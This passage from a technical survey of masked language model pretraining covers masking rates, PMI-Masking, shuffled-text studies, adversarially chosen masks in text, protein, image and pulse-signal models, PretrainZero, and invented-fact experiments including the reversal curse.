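for large $n$ and $d$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of noise to signal and an error of 1 is what a model gets by always guessing zero. With five inputs per example and no noise, the error is 0.98 at a masking rate of 10%, falls to 0.97 at about 28%, and is back above 1 at 50%. Even the best rate hardly beats guessing. When the inputs share a common pattern, the error can fall much further, and the best rate is higher for targets closely tied to that pattern.

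The theory predicts that masking helps only when a model has more parameters than the data can determine, and that the best masking rate depends on the model's size and the task. Image networks behaved this way when Dong and colleagues trained three of them, each twice as wide as the last, on photographs of faces. The best reconstructions came from masking rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, respectively. The theory reproduces the shape of the curves relating reconstruction quality to masking rate well, but it doesn't account for word order and uses prediction error as a proxy for usefulness.

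It also suggested drawing a new masking rate for each example, since different rates bring out different features. For a RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters, rates between 15% and 40% gave an MNLI score of 81.9, compared with 81.5 for a fixed 15% and 81.7 for a fixed 40%. Rates between 0 and 100%, as in masked diffusion models, gave 80.3 and ranked last of the five methods across four tasks. Yet this is the schedule whose loss, with the right weighting, equals the likelihood of the whole text. The best schedule therefore seems to depend on whether the goal is to model the joint distribution or to train a good classifier.

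Dong and colleagues also tested directly how well models fill gaps, using measurements of gene activity in single cells. Models trained with one fixed masking rate reconstructed the hidden values well only over a narrow range of rates, while the model trained on varied rates came close to the best result across its whole range. This is better evidence about hidden content than any of the GLUE scores, and it favours varying the masking rate.

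### Phrases that complete themselves

Random masking often hides a word that a model can predict from the words right next to it. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2021) argued in *PMI-Masking* that this lets a model reach a low loss through shortcuts. For example, if only "chief" is masked in "The newspaper's editor in chief resigned after the merger", the words "editor in" are enough to predict it. A model could give "chief" a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01, without using "newspaper" or "resigned".

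If the mask hides all of "editor in chief", the model has to infer from the rest of the sentence that a senior job at a newspaper is missing. Suppose a model that makes this inference gives "chief" a 10% probability in the third gap, while a model that ignores the wider sentence gives it 0.01%. Their losses are 2.3 and 9.2, although they did equally well when only "chief" was missing. Masking 15% of tokens independently hides only "chief" out of these three words 10.8% of the time and all three 0.34% of the time, so the easy problem is 32 times as common as the hard one.

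Levine and colleagues first tested the idea within single words. BERT's vocabulary splits "eigenvalue" into "e-igen-val-ue", and a model can fill in "igen" from the other pieces. They made such splits more common by cutting the vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which raised the average word length from 1.08 tokens to 2.06. With random masking, the score on a harder version of SQuAD fell from 79.3 to 72.8. When the mask always covered whole words, it fell only from 79.7 to 77.6. Smaller pieces also mean less text fits into the model's input, but this affected both methods equally, so most of the difference between the two drops probably comes from the masks.

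To extend the method to phrases, they needed a way to find words that belong together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_1w_2)=\log\frac{p(w_1w_2)}{p(w_1)\,p(w_2)}$$

Frequency alone would be a poor guide to which phrases to mask. "Book is" occurs 34,772 times in the researchers' corpus and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but "boolean algebra" ranks far higher by pointwise mutual information (PMI). For longer phrases, the researchers scored every way of splitting the phrase into parts and used the lowest score. This excludes "Kuala Lumpur is", which splits easily before "is", and keeps "editor in chief". They listed 800,000 phrases, which covered about half of all tokens, and masked each phrase as a unit.

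After a million training steps, the model trained with PMI-Masking scored 81.4 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 79.6 for random masking and 80.3 for masking random runs of neighbouring words. PMI-Masking reached 80.3 in about half the training time. Its lead over random runs shrank with longer training on the same text.

When Levine and colleagues hid one random token at a time, the model trained with random masks had a perplexity of 2.96, while the PMI model, which did better on the benchmarks, had 21.85. They concluded that skill at predicting single tokens is a poor guide to usefulness. That conclusion is sound, but the test was also unfair to the PMI model. In its training, a mask almost never covered "chief" while leaving "editor in" visible, so a single gap after "editor in" suggested that the hidden word was something else, perhaps a city. By Bayes' rule, the best predictor for PMI masks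 gives "chief" almost no probability there. Some of the model's errors probably come from having learned this pattern, which BERT's masks don't create because they don't depend on the hidden words.

Raising the random masking rate has much the same effect as masking whole phrases. Going from 15% to 40% increases the chance of hiding both words of "Hong Kong" from 2.3% to 16%. Wettig and colleagues counted an eightfold increase across all the PMI phrases, which brought random masks level with PMI masks at 15%. With each method at its best masking rate, random masking did as well as the more elaborate methods, and sometimes better.

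### Training on scrambled text and meaningless labels

If high scores show that a model has learned grammar, training it on text without grammar should ruin those scores. To test this, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled so that no word kept its place. They then fine-tuned the models on normal text. In one test, PAWS, the model has to judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have different meanings. Another test skipped fine-tuning and masked a verb, as in "The keys to the old cabinet [MASK] rusty", to measure whether the model gave a higher probability to the singular or the plural form.

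| Training text | MNLI | PAWS | Masked verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, with some four-word groups kept | 83.8 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Fully shuffled | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Random words with normal frequencies | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| No training before fine-tuning | 65.7 | 56.6 | not tested |

On MNLI, training on shuffled text provided 83% of the benefit of training on normal text. The model trained on random words did much worse. It saw each word just as often, but no longer alongside the words that normally appear in the same sentence. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked prediction succeeds on benchmarks largely because it learns which words occur together.

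This makes a good benchmark score weaker evidence that a model knows grammar, but it doesn't show that masked prediction fails to teach grammar. On the masked verbs, where guessing would score 50%, the normal model was right 91% of the time and the fully shuffled one 59%. This is the only column about hidden words, and it shows the largest loss from shuffling. Part of that loss may be because the shuffled model had never seen a sentence in normal order before the test.

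The experiment also cast doubt on probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to detect some property. A probe for sentence structure scored 87.0 on the normal model, 79.4 on the fully shuffled one and 80.1 on the one that had seen only random words. Since random words have no sentence structure, a score near 80 can't be evidence that a model learned any during its own training. The probe must have learned most of what it needed from its labelled examples.

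One objection to the claim that word order matters little is that models can still learn it during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, accuracy fell noticeably on every task except QNLI and one about duplicate questions. They also trained a network on normal text without any information about word positions, so it could not learn order even during fine-tuning. It scored only 57.2 on PAWS.

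Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that shuffling removes less than it seems to, because they found traces of the original order in models trained on shuffled text. Shuffling whole words leaves the pieces of "flightless" side by side and in order. Even shuffling the pieces leaves a trace, because sentence length and word frequency are related. A word in fortieth place must come from a long sentence, and some words are more common in long sentences. They also found that many tasks outside GLUE need information about word order, often more than fine-tuning can supply.

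A different objection is that the words usually reveal their order. Someone given "bone", "the", "dog", "ate" and "the" can guess that the dog ate the bone. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a trained language model to rearrange shuffled test sentences into their most likely order. Shuffling had lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but after the reordering the drop was small or absent. The most likely order is not always the actual one, though, since a shuffled "man bites dog" could be rearranged into "dog bites man". Sinha and colleagues made a similar point, and took the poor results on masked verbs as evidence that their shuffled models could not reconstruct the original order. The question was still open when *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found only slight differences between normal and shuffled training on word analogies and noted that the competing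 explanations lacked wide validation.

In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?* (2022), Alajrami and Aletras compared ordinary masked prediction with tasks that kept the text but used less meaningful targets. In these tasks, models predicted only the first character of a hidden token, a value based on its character codes, or a random label. In one probe of an eight-layer network, the best layer scored 85.9 after ordinary masked prediction, 85.8 after training on first characters and 86.1 after training on random labels.

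To predict that a hidden word starts with "h", a model has to narrow down the word, so a good score after such training is not very surprising. Random labels have no connection with the text, so no context can help predict them. If a probe scores equally well on a model trained on random labels, it can't be measuring knowledge of hidden words. It may instead be detecting information about the visible words that any network of this design passes along. Equal probe scores also don't show that the models were equally good at anything else. Sinha and colleagues' random-word model had passed the structure probe too, but it was far behind on PAWS.

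### Masked training against next-token training

Devlin and colleagues reported in 2018 that masked training converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training but overtook it in MNLI accuracy almost immediately. By 2025 some of the best text encoders had started as next-token models, but they were also larger and had seen more data. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues controlled for these differences by training 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text, in the same order, and fine-tuning them more than 15,000 times.

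By the end of training, masked prediction was generally better than next-token prediction, most clearly at answering questions. Next-token prediction matched or beat it at labelling individual words, and led on most tasks early in training. On classification and question answering, next-token prediction stayed ahead for up to 10,000 of the 42,000 steps, probably because it learns from every token. It also made fine-tuning less sensitive to the choice of settings. A mixed schedule reliably beat masked prediction alone when it used next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps.

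The comparison changes both the training objective and the available context, since next-token models use only earlier words during training. All the models could use words on both sides during fine-tuning, which was new to the next-token models. Some of masking's advantage may therefore come from training with context on both sides rather than from filling gaps itself.

In May 2026, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* examined where the benefit of mixing masked and next-token prediction comes from. Touchent and de la Clergerie took encoders already trained with masked prediction and adapted them to medical text. One group continued with masked prediction throughout. The other switched to next-token prediction, then returned to masked prediction for a tenth as many tokens. With the same data and computation, the smaller model averaged 61.6 on eight French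 tasks with the detour and 58.9 without it. The gains in English were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, perhaps because the English encoder had already seen medical text.

They then repeated the detour with parts of the smaller French model frozen. Freezing the first eight layers during next-token training cut the score to 59.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score for masked training alone. Freezing the middle layers left it at 61.2. The benefit therefore depended on changes to the early layers that persisted after the return to masked prediction.

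Touchent and de la Clergerie also inserted a made-up medical fact into documents of up to 8,192 tokens and trained a probe to detect it from the single vector that summarises the document. On this yes-or-no question, the probe was right 62.2% of the time for the detour models and 51.6% for the others. This comes closer to testing content than a benchmark average does, but the fact was visible to the model, so the test measures how much of a text the summary vector retains. A model could fill every gap in the same document and still fail this test, because masked prediction scores only the vectors at the hidden positions.

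## Training against an adversary that chooses the masks

In the experiments on masking rates and phrases, researchers fixed the rule for choosing masks before training. Adversarial masking replaces that rule with a second component, often another neural network, that learns which kinds of masks the model fills badly. The model trains on those masks, the second component adjusts to the improved model, and the cycle repeats. A model trained on random masks can still fail on adversarially chosen ones, and adversarial masking seems to address that weakness directly.

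### The min-max objective

Vu, Phung and Haffari (2020), in *Effective Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarially Trained Language Models*, wrote the objective for text as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{S}\;-\log P_\theta(x_S\mid x_{\bar S})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $S$ is a mask of fixed size, $x_S$ is the hidden tokens, and $x_{\bar S}$ is the visible ones. The inner part picks the mask with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the model to lower that loss. Ordinary masked prediction averages the loss over random masks instead of taking the maximum.

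The two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a common kind of gap and 3.0 on a rare kind, while another has a loss of 1.0 on both. If 95% of random masks hide the common kind, the first model has the lower average loss, 0.245. The second model is better under the min-max objective because its worst loss is 1.0 rather than 3.0.

Finding the worst mask exactly is impractical, since there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to hide 15% of a 128-token input. Vu and colleagues instead trained a network to give each mask a probability $q(S)$, and relied on the inequality

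$$\max_S \ell(S)\;\ge\;\sum_S q(S)\,\ell(S)$$

where $\ell(S)$ is the model's loss on mask $S$. The right-hand side is an average, which can't exceed the largest value. Training the network to raise this average makes it put more probability on bad masks. But the inequality also means that a model can have a low loss against the learned adversary and still have a high loss on some mask that the adversary never tries.

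The highest loss may also come from masking something that nobody could predict, such as the result of a die roll. An adversary that kept masking such content would soon leave the model with nothing to learn, so most designs restrict the adversary.

### Adversarial masks for text and proteins

Vu and colleagues used their method to adapt BERT to new kinds of text. They had news articles in which people had labelled the names, but their tweets, financial documents and biomedical papers were unlabelled. They trained BERT on masked text from both the news and the new kind of text. They then used the news labels to teach it to mark names, and tested it on names in the new kind of text.

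Their adversary chooses a mask as follows.

1. BERT reads the complete sentence, and a small network converts its internal vector for each token into a masking probability.
2. The program draws a set containing exactly 15% of the tokens. Suppose it must hide one token out of three, with masking probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Hiding only the first has a weight of $0.5\times0.8\times0.9=0.36$, and the other two choices have weights of 0.09 and 0.04. The program therefore hides the first token 73% of the time. For longer sentences, a recursive calculation gives the right probabilities without listing every set.
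3. BERT trains on the masked sentence.
4. In about 30% of the steps, the small network also adjusts, so that masks with a high loss become more likely.

The experiments compared the adversary with random masking and two simpler rules. One rule favoured masking nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, and the other masked the tokens where BERT's predictions had the highest entropy. The table shows the average gain over random masking on six collections of text. Gains are in points of F1, a score that penalises both missed names and false alarms.

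| Masking rule | No extra text | 500,000 extra sentences | 1 million extra sentences | Training time on the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Part of speech | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 4 hours |
| Uncertainty | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 | 5 hours |
| Adversary | +1.6 | +1.5 | +1.4 | 7 hours |

The uncertainty rule achieved most of the adversary's gain without a second network. All four methods updated BERT the same number of times, but training with the adversary took three hours longer than training with random masking. The comparison doesn't show what random masking would have achieved with that extra time.

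On one biomedical collection, the five favoured word classes made up 71% of the tokens the adversary hid, compared with 45% for random masks. The share was 90% for the part-of-speech rule, but that rule improved performance less. The adversary also tended to hide words that were more common in the new field than in news text, which may explain its advantage.

Masking half of the sentences at random and letting the adversary mask the rest worked better still. With 500,000 extra sentences, the average gain over purely random masking was 3.0 points when calculated from the individual scores, although the paper reports 4.6. With a million, the gain was 1.8. Vu and colleagues had expected a mixture to balance hard and easy words. The mixture may also have helped because the adversary uses the words it hides to choose its masks, which changes the right answer for a gap, and random masks partly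 correct for this.

*Adversarial Contrastive Pre-training for Protein Sequences* (McDermott, Yap and colleagues, 2021) gave the adversary more choices. It chose which amino acids to alter and whether to replace each one with [MASK], leave it unchanged or substitute a particular other amino acid. To keep the two networks from getting stuck on a narrow set of masks, the researchers altered 10% of each sequence at random and let the adversary choose another 10%. They alternated ten updates of the adversary with ten updates of the protein model.

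The comparison model was trained on sequences with 20% of each altered at random. With adversarial training, accuracy at predicting the local shape of a protein chain rose from 72.1% to 72.7%. Accuracy at recognising distantly related proteins rose from 19.2% to 20.0%, but repeated fine-tuning runs varied by up to 2 points. Predictions of stability improved by less than the variation between runs, and predictions of fluorescence did not improve. Only the first gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and even there the researchers repeated the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, which takes much more computation. Adversarial training took about twice the computation, and McDermott and colleagues concluded that the gains probably did not justify it yet. They expected a larger adversary to work better, but their early attempts were too unstable to train.

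### Hiding whole objects in images

If a random mask covers part of a bird's wing, a model can often fill the gap by continuing the colours at its edge. *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022) introduces ADIOS, a method meant to produce masks that hide whole objects or meaningful parts, so that the model has to infer the hidden content from the rest of the scene. One network produces several masks for each picture, usually four or six, that divide the picture between them. A second network, the encoder, converts the complete picture and each masked version into vectors. The encoder is trained to make these vectors match, and the masking network is trained to make them differ.

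ADIOS therefore never reconstructs the missing pixels. Its encoder only has to recover what its own vector for the complete picture contains, a looser task than masked prediction. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) calls the mask a multiplicative adversary because it multiplies the pixel values, whereas the better-known attacks add a small disturbance to them.

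The masking network has an easy way to win, which is to hide the whole picture with one mask and nothing with the others. Shi and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a multiple of a penalty from its score. If a mask covers a share $a$ of the picture, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{\sin(\pi a)}$$

This equals 1 when the mask covers half of the picture, 3.2 when it covers 10% or 90%, and 32 when it covers 1% or 99%. It grows without limit as the share covered approaches 0% or 100%.

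Shi and colleagues added ADIOS to three existing training methods that match the vectors of two altered copies of a picture. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, a simple classifier trained on the vectors had an average accuracy of 59.2% with ADIOS and 57.0% with no masks. Its average accuracy was 46.4% with random masks covering 30% of each picture and 43.7% with random masks covering 75%. The lead of about 13 points over random masks is a poor measure of the adversary's value, because random masks were harmful in this setup. They work well in systems designed for them, which have components that ADIOS lacks. The gain over no masks was only 2.2 points, and each average had a spread of more than 2 points.

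Computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, where the true outline of every object was available, gave better evidence that the choice of mask matters. The classifier listed the combinations of colour and shape in each scene. Its F1 score was 0.373 when masks followed the true outlines and 0.332 when they followed the outlines from a different picture. The two sets of masks covered the same area on average, so the difference came from their placement. ADIOS scored 0.377 without access to the outlines.

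Shi and colleagues also tested whether the encoder relied on backgrounds, a common shortcut for recognizing objects in photographs. They used edited pictures in which the object stood in front of a background from another photograph. Averaged over the three methods, accuracy without ADIOS was 69.4% when the new background came from the same class of object and 45.1% when it came from a random class, a gap of 24.3 points. With ADIOS the gap was 22.9 points, so adversarial masks made the models only slightly less dependent on backgrounds.

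### Keeping the adversary away from noise

Limiting the size of a mask doesn't stop an adversary from hiding noise. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SIGMA-PPG*, working with recordings from the optical pulse sensors in smartwatches and hospital finger clips. A pulse repeats about once a second, so a model can fill a random gap by copying a neighbouring beat. The researchers trained a "teacher" network to hide half of the one-second pieces in a four-minute recording, with the "student" model's loss as its reward. With only this reward, the teacher learned to hide spikes caused by movement or lost contact, which are the least predictable parts and carry no information about the heart.

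Guo and colleagues corrected this by giving each piece a quality score. The score is high if the size of the signal is plausible and its shape is lopsided, like a real pulse wave's. The program standardises the scores, doubles them and adds them to the teacher's scores before drawing a mask. A piece whose quality is one standard deviation above average therefore gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a piece of average quality with the same teacher score. The program also limits how many neighbouring pieces a mask can hide.

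This guided adversary worked better than random masks, masks based only on quality scores, or an unguided adversary. The method depends on knowing in advance what noise looks like, which is easier for a pulse than for text. In an encyclopaedia article, a misprint, an arbitrary catalogue number and a fact that takes thought to infer may all have a high loss.

### PretrainZero

One rough way to test whether a gap can be filled is to have the model try it several times. This idea came from work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to next-token prediction, with a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched the text and 0 otherwise.

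*PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) first tried simple ways of choosing which tokens to predict in Wikipedia. Random next tokens gave more stable training than random spans inside a paragraph. Choosing from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy had worked on a cleaner collection of mathematics problems, but on Wikipedia it made training collapse. Many of those tokens were noisy or unpredictable, so the model's attempts at a given token were often all wrong. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of different attempts at the same problem, so attempts that all receive the same reward provide no training signal.

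In PretrainZero, one language model both chooses the gaps and fills them. Each training step works like this:

1. The model reads a paragraph and, after some reasoning, names a span of one or more consecutive words to hide. The prompt asks for something the context can determine, with a short answer that is as unique as possible and moderately difficult to predict. There are 32 paragraphs and eight proposals for each, which makes 256 masked paragraphs.
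2. The same model reads each masked paragraph, reasons about it and gives an answer. It does this eight times per paragraph.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the hidden words exactly, and 0 otherwise.
4. Each proposal earns the share of the eight answers that were wrong. If all eight were wrong, however, it earns 0.
5. GRPO updates the model on both tasks together, making the better proposals and the better answers more likely.

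The exception in the fourth step is the main safeguard against unguessable words. Suppose each answer has an independent probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward for the proposal is then

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

The average reward is largest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. It is 0.50 for a gap that the model fills correctly half the time, and only 0.07 for one that it fills correctly 1% of the time. The reward therefore favours gaps that the model sometimes fills correctly over those it almost never does.

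The safeguard filters out gaps that the model never fills correctly, but it can't distinguish a gap that needs reasoning from one that allows lucky guesses. If the hidden word were the result of a die roll and the model spread its guesses evenly over the six numbers, the expected reward would be 0.60, close to the maximum. The prompt's request for a unique answer should make such gaps less common. Xing and colleagues also discarded any batch of attempts that were all correct or all incorrect, and any span that appeared eight or more times in its paragraph.

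In one PretrainZero example, the model must fill in the missing word in a statement that Ralph Hanover, a champion racehorse, won seventeen additional "[mask] events". A model trained on random spans answers "stakes" at once. The PretrainZero model considers "stakes" and "championship", then uses the races named nearby to choose "stakes". Both models are right, but "championship" would have earned no reward, even though it also fits the sentence.

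Xing and colleagues trained four models for 2,000 steps each and compared them with models that filled random spans using the same kind of reasoning and rewards. The table shows the average of four scores, one for mathematics and three for tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Random spans | PretrainZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 16.2 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.4 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
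| Qwen3-8B | 37.1 | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.9 | 40.4 | 43.6 |

PretrainZero beat masking random spans by 1.8 to 4.2 points, but the advantage shrank after further training on questions with checkable answers. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 40.5 with earlier PretrainZero training, 38.4 with random-span training and 37.9 with neither.

These gains are larger than those for BERT-style models, but they probably reflect better reasoning more than better knowledge of the hidden words. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 42.5 to 53.1 after training on Wikipedia, which contains few worked problems. Training it on the same text lowered its overall average to 15.9 with ordinary next-token prediction, and to 24.3 when it filled masked words without reasoning.

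The comparison with random spans also does not show how much the adversarial reward contributed. The prompt alone would lead a model to hide names and other meaningful phrases, while a random span may be a fragment such as "of the". A model given the same prompt but no reward for difficulty would have been a useful control.

### Choosing difficult words without an adversary

Several recent methods measure difficulty directly and don't train an adversary. Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, did this for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. They gave each token in the vocabulary its own masking probability and updated it every 200 batches:

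$$w_{\text{new}}=0.2\,w_{\text{old}}+0.8\times0.15\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

If the model keeps predicting a token correctly 90% of the time, that token's masking probability moves towards 1.5%. At 20% accuracy, it moves towards 12%. The program then rescales the probabilities in each text so that they still average 15%.

This raised the average score on seven fine-tuned tasks from 68.5 to 70.0. When the overall masking rate fell from 40% to 15% during training, the score rose from 69.4 to 70.1. A version that measured difficulty by loss instead of accuracy hardly helped at the constant rate, scoring 68.6. The two measures also picked out different tokens as difficult. The loss version favoured proper nouns and word fragments such as "arrog", while the accuracy version favoured adverbs, numbers and verbs. Edman and Fraser suggest that the model often guessed the fragments correctly but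 with a high loss, because other words would also have fitted.

They also doubted the competition's overall score. One of their models, whose training loss had jumped because of a mistake, scored higher overall than any model they had intended to test. Small differences in such averages are weak evidence that one masking rule teaches more than another.

In *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling*, Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026) used an already trained BERT model to find the 15% of tokens with the highest entropy in each text, then trained a new model to predict them. The new model averaged 75.0 on seven GLUE tasks, compared with 73.3 for random masking. Masking the lowest-entropy tokens instead scored 74.8, and alternating between the two scored highest, at 76.2. This suggests that difficulty was not the main reason for the improvement, since masking the easiest tokens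 also beat random masking.

Hiding tokens of medium entropy gave a score of only 57.6. That model performed near chance on MNLI (35.2%, with three possible answers) and on two tasks with two possible answers (close to 50%). This looks more like a training failure than evidence that a model learns nothing from predicting such tokens.

For a smaller model, the highest-entropy masks gave a clearer gain, from 70.9 to 74.1. Srinivasagan and colleagues report that mixing easy and hard tokens hurt this model, with average scores of 62.8 and 64.2 for two kinds of mixture. But the model's individual task scores for those mixtures average 71.9 and 71.8, slightly better than with random masking.

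This method computes entropy with a model that is given the complete text, including the word to be hidden. The entropy therefore measures the model's uncertainty about a visible word, which may differ from how hard the word would be to restore. Vu and colleagues had used the same shortcut because masking tokens one at a time would have required a separate calculation for each.

A masking rule can also be learned without rewarding difficulty. In *Neural Mask Generator*, Kang, Han and Hwang (2020) trained a network that chooses masks, rewarding it for improving the language model's later accuracy on a particular task. They report that it outperformed hand-written masking rules at question answering and text classification. This is a more direct way to get a useful model, but the reward doesn't depend on how well the model predicts the masked text.

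Many words in an image caption are predictable from the other words, so a model can fill them in without looking at the picture. In *MMRPT*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to hide only words that require the picture. They first found the sentences where an existing model attended most to the image. A language model without access to the image then marked the words that a reader could not infer from the text. Each training example hid one marked word or phrase and left out all later sentences, which might have revealed the answer. The model being trained reasoned before answering and received a reward if it produced the hidden phrase or the beginning of it.

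Most scores on seven tests rose by about 0.5 to 1 point. The advantage over the original models grew after both had trained on a separate set of visual mathematics problems. On questions about charts, the original 3-billion-parameter model fell from 84.1% to 67.7%, while the MMRPT version still scored 83.7%. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their masks with random ones, so either result could come from the extra training on captions rather than the choice of which words to mask. They also did not report how often the model could fill the gaps without the picture, which would have tested the central idea directly.

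### Performance against a new adversary

Vu, Shi, McDermott, Guo and Xing and their colleagues all judge adversarial training mainly by accuracy on other tasks. Their main results don't include the trained model's error on the worst mask or against an adversary that wasn't used in its training. The gains they report are therefore evidence that adversarial masks can produce a better starting point for other tasks, but they don't show that the models fill every gap reliably.

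The training loss can't settle this either, because the adversary changes along with the model. A falling loss may mean that the model has improved or that the adversary has got worse at finding its weaknesses. The restrictions on the adversary also move training away from the worst case. PretrainZero gives no reward for a gap that the model always gets wrong, though better reasoning might fill some of those gaps. Guo and colleagues steer the adversary away from unusual signals, and McDermott and colleagues make half of the choices at random. These restrictions sensibly avoid wasting computation on noise, but a model could do well under all of them and still have serious weaknesses.

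To find out, researchers could freeze two models, one trained on random masks and one on adversarial masks, and give both the same fair test, with a new adversary trained against each. If the new adversaries found failures just as easily in both models, adversarial training would have taught the second model to resist only the adversary it trained with.

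## Experiments with invented facts

Scores on other tasks are weak evidence of whether a model can recall the content that its masks hid. Testing recall directly requires knowing what was in the model's training data. If a model trained on the internet gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned it from a biography or from the same question with the answer attached. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that filtering out such questions wouldn't rule out the second possibility, because ungrammatical or French versions could remain.

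In these experiments, researchers invent people and write every sentence the model will see about them, choosing the wording, the order and how often each sentence appears. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers to new questions must then come from those sentences.

### A hundred thousand biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100,000 imaginary people a unique name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major and an employer, all drawn independently at random. The employer determined the city where the person worked. A program turned each profile into six sentences, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ," using about 50 templates for each kind of sentence. Because the draws were independent, a person's university gives no clue to their birthplace, so a model has to memorize the birthplace for each person.

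The researchers trained models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models the question format without revealing the test answers.

The first experiments used next-token models. A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce more than 99% of the details when it reread the text, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly. A probe suggested that the first model had linked a person's employer to all the preceding text instead of to the person. The employer was almost undetectable in that model's internal vectors (about 2% accuracy) until the word just before the employer's name.

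This failure might have come from processing text in only one direction, so Allen-Zhu and Li built a BERT-like model, GBERT. They modified their 12-layer GPT-2 network to let every token attend to every other. Each whole word had a 15% chance of becoming a prediction target, under the 80/10/10 rule. GBERT trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 80,000 for the next-token model. To ask it a question, they added one [MASK] symbol for each token in the correct answer and counted the model's answer as correct only if every token matched.

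GBERT performed well on birth dates and majors but poorly on birthplaces, universities, employers and work cities, even when each person had several varied biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to neighbouring words, which often reveal a masked word. In the birthplace "Bellevue, WA", for example, the city determines the state if only the state is hidden. If only the city is hidden, the state narrows 200 possible cities to a few. The model therefore learns a strong link between the two words but a weak link between the place and the person. At a 15% masking rate, just one of the two words is selected 11 times as often as both, and the model has to find the whole place from the name only when both are hidden.

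Birth dates are different because "October" gives no clue to "2" or "1996", so the person's name is the only useful evidence whichever part the mask hides. Most majors are single words, so no neighbouring word helps the model guess them. With birthplaces, the model can guess a masked word from the words next to it, just as it can complete "editor in chief" without reading the rest of the sentence. This shortcut leaves it unable to say where someone was born.

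GBERT might also have stored the birthplaces and failed only at filling several masks at once. A second test makes this less likely. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the trained network only a person's name and trained a small classifier to pick out each detail from the resulting vector. The classifier succeeded and failed on much the same details as the network had when answering questions, although the classifier didn't have to write anything. Allen-Zhu and Li did not retrain GBERT with masks that always hide a city and its state together, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

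### The reversal curse

Experiments with invented facts also exposed a failure that depends on word order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a next-token model, on statements about imaginary celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order.

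When the descriptions came first in training, the largest model named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time. When the names came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In reverse, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding facts about other celebrities in both orders did not help. Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap with real celebrities, but they treated it as tentative evidence because they didn't know what text the models had been trained on.

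The model doesn't lack the logic, since GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt. The trouble is in recalling a fact from training. In principle, a next-token model even has the information it needs. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{name}\mid\text{description})=\frac{p(\text{name})\,p(\text{description}\mid\text{name})}{\sum_{\text{name}'}p(\text{name}')\,p(\text{description}\mid\text{name}')}$$

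and training on "name, then description" teaches every probability on the right. But using the formula means trying each possible name in turn and checking how well it predicts the description. A model that answers directly doesn't carry out this search.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, showed that the training task matters by training the same network on the same facts in two ways. They used GLM, which can learn by next-token prediction or by blank infilling, in which it sees the text on both sides of a hidden span and writes the span from left to right. After fine-tuning on names followed by descriptions, the 2-billion-parameter version recovered the name from the description 88% of the time with blank infilling and 0% with next-token prediction. From name to description, the trained order, the scores were close, at 72% and 69%. The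 10-billion-parameter version scored 74% and 0% from description to name.

### Fixed and varied masking rates

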